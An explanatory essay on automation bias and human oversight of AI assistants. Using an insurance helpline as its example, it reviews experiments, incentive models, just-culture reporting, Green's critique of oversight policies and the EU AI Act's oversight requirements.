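*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that signaled when to respond. The aid did not signal six of 100 events, and students who used it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not.

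Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it notified them of about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Warning helpline employees that the assistant makes mistakes may therefore achieve little.

Attention also falls when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The insurer's assistant is wrong even less often, in one answer out of 200, so the assumption that checks catch 80% of its errors may be optimistic. If they caught 70%, a £1.20 check would still prevent £3.50 of expected loss.

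The assistant's design and the effort needed to correct it can make this worse. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* (Tech Policy Press) found that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then had more trouble spotting even obvious errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work.

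Some experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found the bias used online workers, who have no stake in the task and earn more by finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of it or none. Helpline employees know their job, but a six-minute limit gives them a reason to hurry too.

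### Accountability for accuracy or for speed

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a similar flight task in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), but told some students they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Students who had to answer for their response times or how well they tracked a target did not show this improvement.

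The insurer's supervisor mostly sees how long employees' calls last, so the employees are in the same position as the students who had to account for their response times. Holding the employees more accountable for call length would probably make them check less.

Accountability also helped in a simulated combat task in which 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

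The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may only be because careful pilots feel more accountable.

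Many firms' AI policies consist largely of reminding people that they are responsible, but this also seems to do little. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which emphasising users' responsibility for the final decision did not help. Showing them ratings of each candidate on several factors, instead of one overall score, did help.

### Paying people to be right

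In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In one experiment with 450 people, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the bonus and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, though they still accepted more than half of it.

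The experiment combined the bonus with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Feedback may have mattered a lot, since in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy after a few rounds in which they learned the right answers. The paper warns that such feedback may be rare in real settings, and a helpline employee gets almost none.

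An employee who hasn't checked an answer could say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested a similar choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose an AI model that nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

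In the fourth experiment, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the time, while those who could consult the AI declined 2% of the time. When each right answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one cost 10 cents, these figures rose to 41% and 8%. The money also raised the share of correct answers among people with AI from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people without AI achieved for the same pay. Losing a job is a much stronger incentive than losing 10 cents, but any one wrong answer is much less likely to lead to it.

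A simple model in Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, shows why that matters. Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that the person is right after making an effort, which costs them λ. The person gains γ for a right answer and loses β for a wrong one. They do better by accepting the AI's answer whenever:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

On the helpline, the AI is right 99.5% of the time (P_AI = 0.995). If checks catch 80% of its errors, checked answers are right 99.9% of the time (P_H = 0.999). Because a check raises the chance of a right answer by only 0.4 percentage points, the employee benefits from checking only if the difference between being right and being wrong matters to them more than 250 times as much as the effort. If going over the time limit bothers them as much as losing £1.20, a wrong answer would have to be, on average,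 as bad for them as losing more than £300.

But most wrong answers cost the employee nothing. Only one caller in four acts on the answer. If, as before, only one in five of the resulting losses leads to a successful claim, the employee is blamed for one wrong answer in 20, so each penalty has to exceed £6,000 to make checking worthwhile for them. Dismissal would be enough, since it cost the employee £8,775 in wages in the earlier example.

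If the assistant's error rate fell to one in 500 answers, the penalty would have to exceed £15,000 to make the employee check. The threat of dismissal would no longer be enough, although a £1.20 check would still prevent £1.60 of expected loss. Blame becomes a weaker motive for checking as AI improves, so a firm that wants checks may have to reward them directly.

That can go wrong too. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people sort distorted images with suggestions from an AI, under three pay schemes:

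| Pay | Accepted the AI's suggestion | Correct answers | Chose to solve the task but gave the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p for each correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 17.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it themselves | 13.0% | 63.2% | 45.4% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it themselves when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 31.8% |

The flat bonus greatly reduced reliance on the AI but made people slightly less accurate. Some of the matching answers must reflect real agreement, but participants also wrote that they chose to "solve" tasks merely to collect the bonus. An employee paid for opening the policy document could likewise open it just to collect the money. The targeted bonus worked better, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that people classify better than the AI does. But the targeted bonus depends on the AI showing when it is unsure, so it wouldn't catch a confident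 mistake about garden walls.

### Defensive behaviour

Someone afraid of approving a wrong answer can reject more answers, but this helps only if they can tell which ones are wrong. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) rejected an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes. More detailed advice and explanations did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

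On the helpline, the safest mistake for the employee is to tell a caller who is covered that they aren't. That caller may pay for the repair and never discover that they had a valid claim, whereas a caller wrongly told that they are covered finds out when the insurer refuses to pay. If the insurer punishes only the mistakes that lead to complaints, its employees have a reason to say no whenever they are unsure.

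*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) warns that people may interfere too much with systems that are far better than they are. It adds that managers may blame users for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust the system. If employees expect this blame, they interfere partly to look useful.

Blame can also push people to follow an AI's advice. In the experiments on medical malpractice, mock jurors thought it more reasonable to accept an AI's standard recommendation than to reject it. A doctor who thinks the recommendation is wrong for a patient therefore has a legal reason to follow it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, suggest that managers who report to others may prefer an algorithm's advice because their audience will see it as objective. They add that the opposite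 could happen, because critical audiences may dwell on an algorithm's known errors.

Defensive decisions are common even without AI. In a 2019 survey by Florian Artinger and colleagues, 950 managers in a public administration said that about a quarter of their most important decisions were defensive, meaning that they chose an option that protected them over one they thought better for the organisation.

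In 2019, the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber estimated what this costs in medicine. They compared American soldiers on active duty, who could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, with the soldiers' families, who could. By their estimate, immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

### Hiding AI use and hiding mistakes

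The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. Of the employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden this and presented AI-generated work as their own. Two thirds had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI.

These answers don't show that fear of blame caused the hiding. Some employees may have wanted credit for the work, and others may have worried about looking lazy. That worry has some basis. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed it, so hiding AI use makes sense only for people who don't expect to be caught.

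Hidden AI use makes checking harder for everyone else. A colleague who believes a person researched a draft will look for different mistakes than they would in AI output, or for none. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the junior lawyer checked his supervisor's additions only for grammar and typos, without knowing that they came from ChatGPT.

Hiding a known mistake can do more damage. Suppose the helpline employee realises an hour after the call that the policy excludes garden walls. If they report the mistake, someone can ring the caller before any builder arrives, and a call that costs about £1.20 could save £4,000. But on the same assumptions as above, there is a 95% chance that no successful claim will follow if they say nothing, so silence is the sensible choice for an employee who would be dismissed for the error.

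When workers don't report an assistant's mistakes, patterns in those mistakes also stay hidden. If the assistant has been searching last year's policies, one report could lead the insurer to correct the answers given to hundreds of later callers. Kroll and colleagues list "no bad news" cultures and active concealment of risk among the conditions that preceded past technological disasters.

Blame makes error counts hard to interpret. In a 1996 study of hospital units, the management scholar Amy Edmondson found higher rates of detected medication errors in better-led nursing teams. She had expected these teams to make fewer errors, but their nurses were apparently more willing to report and discuss them. If an insurer hears of no AI errors, its assistant may be excellent, or its staff may be afraid to report mistakes.

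### Just culture

Airlines and hospitals have tried to increase error reporting by adopting "just culture", an approach that spares people who make honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness. A 2014 EU regulation on aviation reporting protects staff whose actions fit their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

The United States has had a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots don't send their reports to the agency that can punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but not if the violation involved a crime or an accident. In Denmark, air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year before a 2001 law made reporting confidential and free of punishment. They filed more than 900 in the first year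 afterwards.

The increase in Danish reports is far too large to come from a sudden rise in mistakes, so it shows that people reported a larger share of them. It doesn't show that flying became safer, but problems are hard to fix when nobody has reported them.

The psychologist James Reason proposed separating honest mistakes from reckless ones by asking whether a similarly qualified person might have done the same in the same situation. An employee who relayed an answer under a six-minute limit would pass this test if colleagues did the same. An employee would fail it if they had time to check, had just seen the assistant misstate the same clause, and still told the caller "you're covered". The manager applying the test may have set the time limit, so someone outside the team should probably decide.

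One objection is that people take less care when they know they won't be punished. An employee could skip every check and just report the errors that come to light. Some evidence supports this kind of worry. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found in 2022 that preventable harm to hospital patients increased in American states that capped certain malpractice damages. Frakes and Gruber's study of military hospitals found no such harm, possibly because the two studies measured the effects of different protections. A cap changes what hospitals and doctors expect to pay across a whole state, while the military rule protected care for one group of patients.

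Neither study tested discipline inside a firm. A firm can also follow just culture and still pay for errors. The insurer could compensate every misled caller and promise not to punish an employee who reports an honest mistake within a day. The insurer would still have a reason to allow time for checks, and employees would no longer have a reason to hide errors. The promise shouldn't cover an employee who deliberately skips a check they had time to make.

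### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, doubts that checking by people can do what the law expects of it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and made an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
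2. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot perform this oversight well.
3. So the condition gives false reassurance and makes flawed algorithms look acceptable.
4. When an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

The last step describes a moral crumple zone that a rule has created in advance. Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency goes ahead.

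People do sometimes catch a tool's errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied an American child welfare hotline in 2020, where a technical fault had caused a tool to show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But they had other information about each family and were used to making the decision themselves, so the study supports oversight under good conditions like these more than it supports a general requirement.

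Another reply is that removing the human could be worse. Without the employee, all of the assistant's false answers would reach callers, whereas even poor checks would stop some. Green could accept this, having asked for evidence of how much the human helps, not for the human's removal. The reply also fails if the firm would not have risked using the assistant without an employee in between, because the employee's presence then makes the risk possible as well as reducing it.

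Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people should set rules and conditions for escalation before an AI agent acts, because they cannot review each of its many small actions. An insurer could, for example, have its assistant pass every question about repairs over £1,000 to a specialist. The manager who chose that threshold would then be answerable for it, which puts responsibility closer to the person with control.

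### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring and pricing life or health insurance. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system.

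Article 26 requires the deploying firm to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Neither article mentions time, though "support" could reasonably include it. Gaube and colleagues list available time and resources among the organisational conditions for effective oversight.

The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the duties will not cover most relayed errors. A helpline assistant that answers home insurance questions is probably not high-risk, and neither is a chatbot that a lawyer uses for research.

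In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise the Act's approach. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but design and working conditions also cause it, and the deploying firm controls many of those conditions. The duty would also be hard to enforce because it is difficult to prove that a decision resulted from bias rather than reasonable trust. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should draw on current research and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

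Skitka's study supports this criticism, since the students knew that their aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A provider could satisfy a duty of awareness by adding a warning to the helpline screen, but the warning would not change the six-minute limit.

The Act places its duties on companies, not on the individual overseer, which partly answers Green. A firm that gives an untrained person no authority to reject the AI's output would itself breach the Act. But a firm could give the overseer only what Faas and colleagues call "pseudo-choices", such as a button to reject the AI's answer with no usable alternative. They argue this should not satisfy the Act.

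### How to recognise real checking

Firms often count how many AI answers their staff reject, but that count alone is a poor measure of how well staff catch errors. Suppose two employees each review 1,000 answers, five of them false, and each rejects 50. One catches four of the false answers, while the other rejects answers at random and would catch about one false answer for every 4,000 reviewed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites the better standard of whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

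Measuring this on the helpline is difficult because errors are rare. An audit of 1,000 answers would contain about five false ones, too few to tell whether employees catch 80% of them or 40%. Airports face the same problem and insert pictures of fake weapons into real X-ray images. The insurer could plant 50 false answers among the 1,000 and have the software reveal each one before the employee can read it to the caller. Employees who catch 80% would find about 40 of them, and those who catch 40% would find about 20. Planting errors would also make them more common, which might help employees stay alert.

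The results could easily become another reason to punish people. Gies Business (2020) describes an experiment with 87 students in which frequent performance reports made them focus on avoiding failure and do worse on a reasoning test. The insurer would learn more by first asking why a whole team missed the same planted error.

Other signs of real checking can be seen without an experiment. Employees sometimes report a problem that leads someone to correct a document or change the assistant. They can say what they compared the answer with. They can also take longer than six minutes to correct a false answer without having to justify the time to a supervisor.
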